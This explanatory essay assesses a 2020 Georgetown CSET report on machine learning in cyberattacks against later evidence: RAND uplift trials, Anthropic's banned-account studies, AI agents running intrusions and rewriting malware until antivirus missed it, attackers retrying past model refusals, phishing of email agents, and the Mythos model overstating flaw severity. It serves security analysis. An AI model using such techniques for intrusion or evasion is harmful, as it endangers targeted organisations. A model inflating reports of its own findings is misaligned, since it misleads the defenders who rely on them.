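# "Automating Cyber Attacks" (2020): what a Georgetown report expected machine learning to do for hackers, and how its judgments have held up

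## The report's question and the terms it uses

*Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality* is a study of what machine learning could do for hackers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded in 2019 within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, published it in November 2020. Ben Buchanan, who then directed CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, wrote it with John Bansemer, Dakota Cary, Jack Lucas and Micah Musser. They wrote for policymakers rather than engineers and deliberately used some technical terms loosely.

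Hackers already automate much of their work. Their programs scan networks for weak machines, collect passwords and spread from one computer to the next, and none of this requires machine learning. In a research agenda that CSET released in May 2020, Buchanan asked how far machine learning would "reshape or supercharge" the sequence of steps in an attack, given that human operators already used ordinary automation well. The November report addresses that question by examining what machine learning can add to hacking beyond what ordinary automation already does. The first of its three parts describes how attacks work and how much of them ordinary software can handle. The second covers several kinds of machine learning and where each might help an attacker, and the third presents conclusions about the technology and about competition between states.

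The report opens with two attacks from the 1980s. In August 1986 an intruder broke into computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Computer time there cost $300 an hour, and an early sign of trouble was a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer on the staff, investigated. He and his colleagues let the intruder carry on while they printed out every keystroke. Stoll (1988) recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the man tried to enter about 450 computers over the next ten months, chiefly at military sites and defence contractors, and got into more than 30. His methods were crude. He tried account names such as "guest" with common passwords, which worked on about 5 percent of the machines.

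The little automation involved was mostly on the defenders' side, where alarms set off a pager whenever the intruder logged in. To keep him connected, the defenders planted fake files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for telephone technicians to finish tracing the call to Germany. German authorities later charged the intruder, Markus Hess, and four associates with espionage for their roles in passing material to the KGB.

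The other attack took hours, and it was the work of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine with nobody directing it. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the worm, which began to spread across the internet on 2 November 1988. Buchanan and colleagues use Stoll's count, which is that it disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation for the US Congress, gives a higher figure of "reportedly" up to 6,000, on a network of more than 60,000. Morris had built in no way to control the worm, and he apparently did far more damage than he intended.

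Buchanan and colleagues place these cases at opposite ends of a spectrum, from patient people working by hand to fast code that runs without human direction. Both kinds of attack continued in 2020, though the people working by hand had better tools and those who wrote self-running code had more control over it.

### The kill chain

*Automating Cyber Attacks* divides an attack into the phases of the cyber kill chain to show where automation helps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced this model in 2010 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They borrowed the term from American military targeting doctrine, where the chain runs from finding a target to assessing the strike, and a single failed link interrupts the whole process. They argued that an intrusion has the same weakness, because the intruder has to get through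 every phase and a defender can stop the attack at any of them.

Their chain had seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Buchanan and colleagues use six. They have no separate steps for exploitation (the moment at which the intruder's code first runs) or installation (leaving a back door for later use), and they make a step of pivoting, the movement from machine to machine that Hutchins and colleagues had counted under the last phase. The six steps, each with one of the report's own examples, are these:

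1. Reconnaissance: attackers choose a target and gather information about its people and machines. Nmap, a free scanner available since the late 1990s, probes a network for the devices on it and the software they run.
2. Weaponization: attackers find a vulnerability (a flaw they can use) in the target's software and join malicious code to an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Metasploit offers thousands of ready-made exploits, ranked by reliability among other things, and can test whether a machine is open to them. In 2020 it could not devise new ones.
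3. Delivery: attackers get the code onto the target's system, through a technical weakness or by fooling a person. In 2016 Russian military intelligence sent more than 9,000 links in spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive messages written for a particular recipient, in a campaign against leading figures in the US Democratic Party.
4. Command and control: attackers open a channel to send instructions to their code and receive data back. HAMMERTOSS, which a Russian group used in 2015, checked a Twitter account for a key and a link, followed the link to a photograph on the code-sharing site GitHub, and decrypted the orders hidden in the picture. It did this only in working hours, to blend in with office traffic.
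5. Pivoting: attackers use one compromised machine to gain wider permissions and reach others. Mimikatz collects the login details that Windows keeps in memory and uses them to open every other machine on which the same user has an account.
6. Actions on objective: attackers do what they came for, most often stealing data. Chinese hackers who wanted the plans of the C-17, an American military transport aircraft, could not copy everything without arousing suspicion, so they sent lists of thousands of file names to Su Bin, an aviation expert in Canada, who marked by hand the ones worth taking.

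"Automating Cyber Attacks" concedes that the model makes operations look "overly linear". Attackers skip steps or merge several in one tool. The Morris worm, for example, had no command and control. Attackers also return to earlier steps. An intruder who has taken over one employee's mailbox may use it to send spear-phishing messages to colleagues with higher privileges, going from pivoting back to delivery. The chain is best read as a checklist of tasks, some of which a given attacker will not need.

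Two Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid show what changes when software takes over one of those tasks. In 2015 the attackers hit three regional electricity distributors, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to an analysis by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. The attackers had automated tools for reconnaissance and for wiping data, but they caused the blackout by hand. They took control of the distributors' computers and clicked through the controls that open circuit breakers, while the staff watched the cursors move. Each substation needed its own human attacker, and video suggests that the attackers were still learning the controls as they went.

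A year later the attackers returned with code that security analysts named CRASHOVERRIDE, or Industroyer. Its core module could find the circuit breaker controls and toggle them automatically. Analysts judged that its makers could easily adapt it to grids elsewhere in Europe and in the Middle East, Asia and the United States. Somebody still had to understand how such grids work, but could now learn this once, in advance, and build the knowledge into the program. Buchanan and colleagues call the attack perhaps the most powerful sign yet of the part automation would play in offensive operations. They present it as an example of what automation could already do without machine learning, which makes it hard for any newer technique to offer a large improvement.

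### Rules and learning

Rule-based automation is software that carries out steps its programmers wrote in advance. Machine learning is software that improves at a measurable objective by learning from data or from trial and error. "Automating Cyber Attacks" adds that machine learning is not by definition more powerful or sophisticated than rule-based automation, and explains the difference with a program for guessing passwords.

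In a rule-based password-guessing program, people have to devise and write each rule, such as combining common dictionary words or replacing "S" with "$". A machine learning program would instead learn from a large set of real passwords which combinations of letters and numbers are most common. It could keep adjusting based on which guesses succeeded, or as data breaches exposed new passwords.

Which program does better depends on the situation. If companies track their customers' favourite passwords and discourage the ones that become too common, the rules become outdated unless someone rewrites them, while the learning program can adapt to customers' new habits. But if the attacker wants to open only a few accounts and can make only a few guesses, the learning program has too little data to improve, and the rule-based program does better. Buchanan and colleagues regard this shortage of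 data as a recurring problem in offensive operations.

A machine learning system needs an objective, meaning a score to improve. A password guesser has an obvious one, the number of accounts it opens, perhaps weighted by their importance. Much of an intrusion has no such score. An attacker choosing a command and control channel, for instance, usually has to trade off speed, stealth and resistance to being shut down. Someone would have to combine those qualities into a single number before a system could learn to improve the channel.

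The authors then sort machine learning into four groups, which overlap, since some of the most striking systems combine several methods.

Supervised learning works from labelled examples. Given thousands of emails marked as spam or not spam, a system learns which patterns go with each label. The same approach can rank vulnerabilities. The developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System used antivirus companies' data to predict which known flaws attackers would exploit, and found that defenders could reach the same level of security while fixing 76 percent fewer flaws than under an older severity scale. An attacker could use the same ranking to look for potent flaws that defenders are leaving for later.

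Buchanan and colleagues use "adversarial learning" to mean any AI built to beat another system, whether or not that other system is an AI. In 2016, for example, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that work, to alter malicious code until antivirus software failed to recognise it. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that specialists use "adversarial" far more narrowly. Many specialists would think first of generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. The authors also write of "adversarial attacks" on machine learning systems, where someone doctors the training data or the input to make the system fail. This is closer to ordinary technical usage.

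Generative learning produces new text, sound, images or video that fit a given pattern. It can imitate a particular person's writing style. It might also make an intruder's command and control messages look like a network's normal traffic, a subtler disguise than communicating only during office hours, as HAMMERTOSS did.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the "agent" tries out actions in an environment and learns which ones earn reward. To train an agent to play the video game Pong, programmers used the game's score as the reward. They specified the outcome they wanted and left the agent to discover how to achieve it, so an agent trained this way can find strategies that nobody taught it.

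OpenAI presented GPT-3, the most advanced text generator in the report, in May 2020, six months before CSET published. GPT-3 is a large language model, a machine learning system trained on very large amounts of text. In 2020 such models wrote text but did not operate other software on their own, and no AI system at the time could carry out an intrusion against a real, defended organisation by itself. Buchanan and colleagues describe an intruder's quick reasoning inside a network about which users, machines and data are within reach as something "only a human on the keyboard can do right now".

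In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in their own software and attacked their rivals' machines without human help. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, thought the contest had proved such autonomy feasible, but that the security products then on the market were only reaching the stage of pre-programmed workflows of the form "if this is true, then do x". According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy research institute IAPS, the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets appears to be an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025.

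### The five core conclusions

CSET lists five core conclusions in its summary of the report:

- Existing automation is powerful and meets the objectives of many attackers, so most of them have no obvious need for machine learning. This may change if current methods become less effective or machine learning becomes more accessible.
- In the near term, machine learning could increase both the scale and the success rate of spear-phishing and other ways of deceiving people.
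- Of the techniques the authors review, reinforcement learning promises the most operational impact over the medium to long term. Its potential is speculative, but it could reshape how attackers plan and execute operations.
- Machine learning systems have substantial limitations: they rely on relevant data, they are weak against adversarial attacks, and they are complex to deploy.
- Many machine learning capabilities can serve attack and defence alike. The advantage goes to whoever has the resources and expertise to use them best, rather than always to one side.

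## Why the report expected most attackers to do without machine learning

CSET's first conclusion, that most attackers have no obvious need for machine learning, depends on arguments that Buchanan and colleagues make in different parts of the report. Put together, they come to four premises:

1. Attackers take up a technique only if it is simpler, cheaper or more effective than what they have, and ordinary automation already serves most of them.
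2. Machine learning needs data, and an attacker can often get the right data only by breaking in first, after which the help matters less.
3. Machine learning systems are easy to fool and fail unpredictably.
4. People who know machine learning are scarcer than people who know hacking, and people who know both are scarcer still.

The premise about cost assumes that attackers, especially states, are generally rational. A new technique has to beat free tools that already work well, such as Metasploit and Mimikatz. NotPetya, the Russian worm of 2017, did billions of dollars of damage using a common password-stealing tool and a known flaw. Even if a new technique succeeded, attackers would keep using the old tools, because the networks and operating systems they attack would stay the same. "Automating Cyber Attacks" compares this to armies, which replaced horses with helicopters but kept their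 rifles.

"Automating Cyber Attacks" describes a "chicken vs egg dilemma" over data. A system would need a company's emails to imitate the way its employees write to each other, and records of the company's normal traffic to hide an intruder's commands in it. Both are inside the network, where the defenders can already use them. An attacker who gets in far enough to copy them often has enough access to carry on without machine learning. Public datasets were little help because few large ones existed for offensive operations, and a state that wanted its own would have to spend years and a good deal of money.

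Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, gives an example of machine learning's unreliability. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber made an adversarial attack on an antivirus product from Cylance after finding that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached such sequences to 384 malicious files, the product passed 84 percent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that this was a "universal" bypass and said it had soon fixed the flaw. Buchanan and colleagues expected attackers' machine learning systems to have the same weakness, which defenders could exploit.

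Governments and technology companies were competing for a small number of machine learning researchers, and both had reasons to assign them to general applications. That left less of the researchers' time for hacking tools, at least in the near term.

In addition to these four premises, much of an intrusion has no single score for a system to improve, as described earlier.

The report also allowed that more attackers might turn to machine learning if existing automation became less effective or machine learning became more accessible. It considered greater accessibility quite possible, because new technology often starts with a few experts and ends up in a package that anyone can use. Its example of an easy tool was American Fuzzy Lop, a free fuzzer (a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software and watches for crashes). American Fuzzy Lop uses a genetic algorithm, which most specialists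 would not count as machine learning. If hacking tools that do use machine learning became widely available, easy to use and highly successful, attackers would have every reason to adopt them.

### A forecast without dates

This forecast is hard to test. Buchanan and colleagues expect no fundamental change to the kill chain in the "near- to mid-term", but they do not say how many years that covers. They also give no probabilities and no figure for "most attackers".

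The forecast did well if the near term means about three years. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* still reported no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. But the forecast is much harder to defend if the middle term includes 2026.

The exception also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If most attackers now used machine learning because it had become cheap and easy, that would be consistent with the forecast, which allowed for it. The forecast would clearly fail only if attackers flocked to tools that were still difficult and no better than the old ones, or ignored tools that were easy and effective, and neither is likely.

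The report's premises are easier to test. If machine learning gives attackers real help without any data from the target, lack of data no longer holds them back. If people with no training in machine learning can use it to hack, the shortage of experts matters less. The report does call its assessments preliminary, and its conclusions begin with a list of unknowns, including whether progress in machine learning would stall.

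### Chatbots, agents and novices

General-purpose language models weaken the report's premises about both data and skills. The developer has already trained the model, so an attacker can ask for a working program without first stealing anything from the victim. The attacker can also give instructions in plain language. Inside knowledge of the target still helps, for instance in blending into its traffic, but attackers no longer need it to get started. The talent market drew researchers towards general applications, as the report expected, but those applications turned out to be useful for hacking.

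RAND, an American research institute, has measured how useful AI models are to attackers, with two very different results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted hacking challenges, and half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three chains, each a complete attack.

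Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was not significant either. The models' safeguards refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up attempts.

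The chatbots may still have helped. The trial divided 157 people into two groups and several skill levels, so each comparison involved few people, and a real gain could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable beginners to complete a difficult attack.

RAND published the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), four weeks later, in June 2026. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands as well as writing them, with models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their prompts and intervened only when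 a process got stuck.

The second study tested agents rather than running a new trial with beginners, so the claim about novices in its title is an inference. It is reasonable, since anybody could have typed such prompts, although installing the agent might put some people off. The researchers also both used newer models and let them act on their own, and the results do not show how much each change contributed.

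A larger limitation is that nobody was defending the machines. The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. That gives the solver a single measurable objective, which real operations often lack. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that hacking suits AI training because a computer can automatically check many of its tasks, such as whether an exploit works. This is a good answer to the 2020 report's point about objectives when the task is to break in, but a weaker one when the task is to stay hidden for months from people who are looking. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders.

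Competitions suggest that skill still made a difference in early 2026. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages that contestants exchanged with an AI assistant. Many teams had meant to work alongside it but, short of time, handed it whole tasks. How well this worked depended strongly on expertise, because experts gave the assistant much richer technical detail. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box found a similar pattern when it compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in its own contest. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. This conflicts with RAND's trial, which hinted that novices gain most.

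Still, the skill in question is hacking. Buchanan and colleagues were worried about a shortage of hackers who could also build machine learning systems, and using a ready-made assistant does not require that ability. Their premise about expertise is therefore much weaker now, even if expert hackers continue to get better results.

### What one company's banned accounts reveal

Tests measure what attackers could do, but some of the most detailed evidence of what they have chosen to do comes from Anthropic, whose staff investigate misuse of its Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

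Most of these 832 attackers wanted help with preparation, and 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, the part of pivoting in which an intruder moves from one machine to the next. This roughly fits the 2020 report, which described machine learning's application to offensive operations as narrow.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher, however, rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Their risk score adds up the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the score, which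 fits the idea that expertise has become less of a barrier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, makes the stronger claim that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals working for money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims, which the company judges would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, spanning over 40 corporate customers of a software provider, in about 34 hours.

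In another case, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if they did, rewrite it until it passed. Ordinary malicious code becomes less effective once defenders learn to recognise it, which is one of the two conditions under which Buchanan and colleagues said attackers might turn to machine learning. The group had also found a part of stealth that is easy to score, since a security product either raises an alarm or does not.

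Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its data leaves out attackers who use a competitor's model, run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on their own machines, or use no AI at all. The 832 accounts are a count of users without a total, so they don't give a proportion, and the company chose the cases in the September report because they were notable rather than typical. Neither source can establish whether most attackers use machine learning.

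Attackers still seem to want whatever is cheap and works, as the 2020 report assumed, but that now favors machine learning. Part of the reason is that the report mostly treats machine learning and ordinary automation as competitors. An AI agent can operate ordinary tools, so the quality of those tools has become a reason to use machine learning rather than do without it. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, an existing scanner. The spies behind the AI-run campaign of November 2025 connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools.

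Machine learning is still unreliable, as the report said, but this now does less to hold attackers back. AI models refuse requests, get stuck and make mistakes. Withers argues that such failures hurt defenders more, because attackers who do not mind collateral damage have less to lose. Attackers can also try again. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, about a detection system that stops 99 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. A criminal can therefore use a tool that usually fails, as long as each failure does the criminal little harm. A spy whose first mistake may expose the whole operation has more reason to be careful, so the report's argument still largely applies to that kind of attacker.

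### Attackers, defenders and great powers

Buchanan and colleagues called the question of whether machine learning will benefit attackers or defenders "almost certainly far too broad to be useful". A fuzzer, for instance, finds flaws that a software company can repair and an intruder can exploit. They concluded that machine learning would favour powerful states and organisations more than it favoured attack or defence. Data, expertise and the computing power to simulate realistic networks all cost money, and a state that could pay for them would become better at both attack and defence. They advised the United States to start early. They also warned that the barriers might fall, and that other states could then use ready-made tools against poorly defended targets such as municipal governments.

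Two later CSET reports cite this work, and neither disputes it. One is its companion on defence, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021). Musser had co-written the 2020 report, but the companion cites it as part of a "nearly endless stream" of speculation about how AI will intensify attacks. That is an odd description of a report that expected most attackers to manage without AI. Musser and Garriott also find no clear-cut advantage for either side overall, but conclude that text generation probably favours attackers, while attack detection and honeypots (decoy machines that lure intruders) mostly favour defenders. This supports the complaint that the general question of which side benefits is too broad, and suggests that narrower questions can be answered.

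The other is Hoffman's, which cites the report on malicious code that works without instructions from an outside server, and on attackers' use of machine learning. Its main argument complicates the advice to great powers. A state needs to know how a rival's machine learning defences work to fool them reliably, and how the rival attacks to train its own. Both needs give it a reason to break into the rival's networks early, and a government that discovers such an intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case rather than a prediction, but it shows how two great powers could both become more capable and end up less secure.

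In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) takes up the same question with language models in mind. He collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about the character of cyber conflict, and considers how AI might affect each. Lohn, who is at CSET and commented on a draft of the 2020 report, also finds the subject "too multifaceted for a single answer". But he thinks it is useful to ask how AI shifts each part of the balance, so that policy can favour defence. He also distinguishes a future in which a few organisations control access to advanced AI from one in which it spreads freely. The claim that great powers gain most is much more plausible in the first.

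Withers is more willing to pick a side. He agrees that the advantage will vary from tool to tool, but he sees several ways AI could come to favour attackers. For example, if the best models stay expensive to run, defenders will not be able to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. This partly supports the CSET report, since high costs would favour well-funded attackers. But RAND's bill came to less than $20, which suggests that cost is no obstacle where the target is vulnerable and nobody is watching it.

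Many real targets are like that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which rely heavily on old software and have too few security staff. Well-equipped companies may be able to use AI to prove mathematically that their software is free of certain flaws, but this does little for a company that struggles to install updates. Buchanan and colleagues had similarly warned that organisations with fewer resources might struggle against automated attacks. Their claim that the strong gain most therefore looks sound for defenders.

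The report's judgment looks weaker on the attackers' side. The United States has done roughly what the report advised. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI". Russia's spies have adopted it too. But if Anthropic is right about the gap in labour and tools, individual criminals have gained more than states relative to where they started, because states already had skilled people. The report expected states to overcome the barriers by building their own capabilities, but companies built them instead and rent them to anyone who can pay a small bill and get past the safeguards.

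## Where the report expected gains: phishing, software flaws and planning an attack

Buchanan and colleagues doubted that most attackers needed machine learning, but they identified three tasks where it might help. They were most confident about spear-phishing. They thought machine learning would probably also help find software flaws, though they called this "a matter of continued debate". The third task, planning an attack, was the most speculative.

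### Spear-phishing

Spear-phishing was a natural place to start because it was popular and slow. In a 2019 Verizon study that Buchanan and colleagues cite, 78 percent of attackers engaged in cyber-espionage used it, and people still did most of the work by hand. A program that drafted the messages would let attackers reach more targets and spend their time on other steps. Buchanan and colleagues argued that attackers would see a major gain even if the machine removed only 80 percent of the work. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, but a reduction of that size would let an attacker send five times as many messages with the same amount of work.

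The report gives four pieces of evidence that machine learning could help with phishing. GPT-3 could imitate an author's style after seeing a few examples. Machine translation was improving, which would remove the mistakes that native speakers notice in many phishing emails and let an attacker write one message and translate it into many languages. In 2019 a criminal used a generated imitation of a chief executive's voice to get someone at a UK-based energy company to transfer $243,000. And a program called SNAP_R had sent people machine-written tweets, many of which got clicks. The voice fraud shows that such an imitation can work once. The report gives success rates only for SNAP_R, and they are less impressive than it suggests.

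John Seymour and Philip Tully, of the security company ZeroFOX, presented SNAP_R in 2016. It chose Twitter users who seemed valuable or easy to fool, and sent each of them a tweet with a harmless link on a topic the person had posted about. Buchanan and colleagues give its success rate as 66 percent, but Seymour and Tully, in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, reported "between 30% and 66%" in tests on 90 users. The range is wide because automated crawlers also visit links, and every link in the test had received a visit. Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, took 30 percent to be human clicks because they came through Twitter's own application. The upper bound of 66 percent adds another 36 percent, for visits from countries where they thought crawlers unlikely to operate.

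The report's other figure, 20 percent, is correct. In *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter*, Bossetta (2018) used a modified SNAP_R to send tweets to 138 politically active users before Twitter restricted the account, and 27 of them clicked. His version generated text with a Markov model, which chooses each word according to how often it follows the previous one in the target's own tweets. Seymour and Tully had warned that such models often produce nonsense. Bossetta also attached a preview with a headline about breaking news of a political scandal. He had no comparison group, so the headline may have drawn most of the clicks, not the machine-written text.

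The CSET report does not mention a contest in the 2018 paper that is more informative than either click rate. For two hours, the program competed with a person who sent ready-made messages to a chosen group. The program reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. The program got more than five times as many clicks, but at most 34 percent of its targets clicked, compared with at most 38 percent of the person's. Buchanan and colleagues forecast gains in both the scale and the success rate of spear-phishing, and this result supports only the forecast about scale. But the program was running without its scheduling feature, which Seymour and Tully say drastically reduced its click rate.

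Buchanan and colleagues saw that text generators tended to ramble and to end messages clumsily, a weakness the generators have since lost. Their success rate at phishing is harder to establish, partly because a realistic test means deceiving people who have not agreed to it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoids this problem by asking participants to rate how suspicious emails seem. One group rated three emails written by a language model, and another rated three real phishing emails from an industry collection. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. This design can show whether machine-written emails look less suspicious than criminals' own, but not how often employees would fall for them, because people may find an email plausible without clicking on it, and participants rating emails may be more careful than employees in a hurry.

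According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), about 9 to 20 percent of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations. Bossetta's crude tweets were at the top of that range. People may be less guarded on Twitter than with email, but the comparison suggests that good writing matters less than one might expect, and that the larger gain comes from sending more messages.

Public information also turned out to be enough to personalise a message. Buchanan and colleagues thought a large campaign would probably need emails from inside the target organisation, yet SNAP_R, their main example, had used only public posts. They also assumed that a person would read the message, but phishers can now target AI agents that handle email for their users. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* finds that these agents can fail more than 97 percent of the time in the worst case, when someone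 has chosen their instructions to make them fail.

### Finding flaws in software

The report's case for using machine learning to find software flaws began with fuzzers. A fuzzer that learns produces thousands of inputs, keeps the ones that made the program behave unexpectedly, and alters those to make the next batch. It can also learn what input structure the program expects and look for subtle ways to violate it, so it spends less time on inputs that the program simply rejects. Buchanan and colleagues reasoned that finding flaws takes a lot of data and depends on recognising patterns, which machine learning does well. But they also saw promise in fuzzers that did not learn, and wrote that there would "always be a significant role for humans" in finding and exploiting flaws.

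In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it withheld from the public because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed intensively. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The same publication launched a programme to give makers of critical software early access to the model.

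Mythos reads a program's code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to check. The researchers' prompt was essentially a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Buchanan and colleagues were right that machine learning would help, but the help came from general programming skill rather than from better guesses about which inputs a fuzzer should try.

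Exploit writing improved even more. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. Still, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call this ability "a step-change over previous frontier models".

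In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. There is some evidence against the first claim. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But this comparison comes from Anthropic, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic also says publicly available models are very good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them, so the two sides disagree less than Schneier's tone suggests.

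Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reported that Mythos had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, by the model's own estimate. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as serious. Repairs were much slower. By the company's count at the time, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all kinds to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been patched. Some of the people who maintain this software, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

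Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Less than 10 percent of 26,153 findings had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, though Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. Of the flaws that both Mythos and the maintainers had rated, Mythos rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings are real. The withdrawals are not enough to refute that claim, because the ledger covers only a small part of the findings. The evidence that Mythos overstates severity is stronger, because the earlier check also suggested this.

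Another of the report's examples is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which ranks known flaws using information such as the software's maker, the flaw's severity and whether malicious code for it exists. With a backlog of thousands of unrepaired flaws, defenders need a good ranking more than they did in 2020. But Mythos can write exploits for publicly known flaws without human help, work that has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. If attackers can do the same, a lack of existing malicious code will be a much weaker sign that a flaw can wait to be repaired.

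The report claimed that people would always have a significant role. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos found almost all of its flaws without human intervention after the first prompt, and sometimes wrote the exploits unaided too. People still check the findings, report them and repair the software, and Anthropic says that this work now limits progress. But most of it is defenders' work. An attacker doesn't need to notify anyone or write a patch, and can test an exploit by running it.

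For the more routine work of finding and exploiting flaws, "always" held true for less than six years, but people may keep the role of discovering whole new classes of weakness for longer. Buchanan now advises Anthropic, and his name is on its assessment of Mythos. In ChinaTalk's interview *Mythos and National Power*, he pointed out that the flaws the model finds all make sense to a human once someone explains them, whereas human researchers have sometimes discovered an entirely new class. Such discoveries are significant, but few human hackers have ever made one.

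Buchanan and colleagues also expected machine learning to make it significantly easier to evade antivirus software and other defences. Their evidence was mostly laboratory research, plus speculation that Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, used machine learning to recognise decoys. By September 2026, suspected Russian spies had used AI agents for this kind of work in real operations.

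### Planning an attack

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games, and Buchanan and colleagues use games to explain its appeal. Programmers can write out the rules for winning at tic-tac-toe, and a chess program can learn by imitating grandmasters. For Go, it works better to let the program play against itself, because it can discover strategies no human has used. Video games such as StarCraft II are harder still, because players do not take turns, have a vast number of choices and cannot see everything their opponent is doing. An intruder has a similar problem, since the only way to learn what is on a network is to explore it, and every move may set off an alarm.

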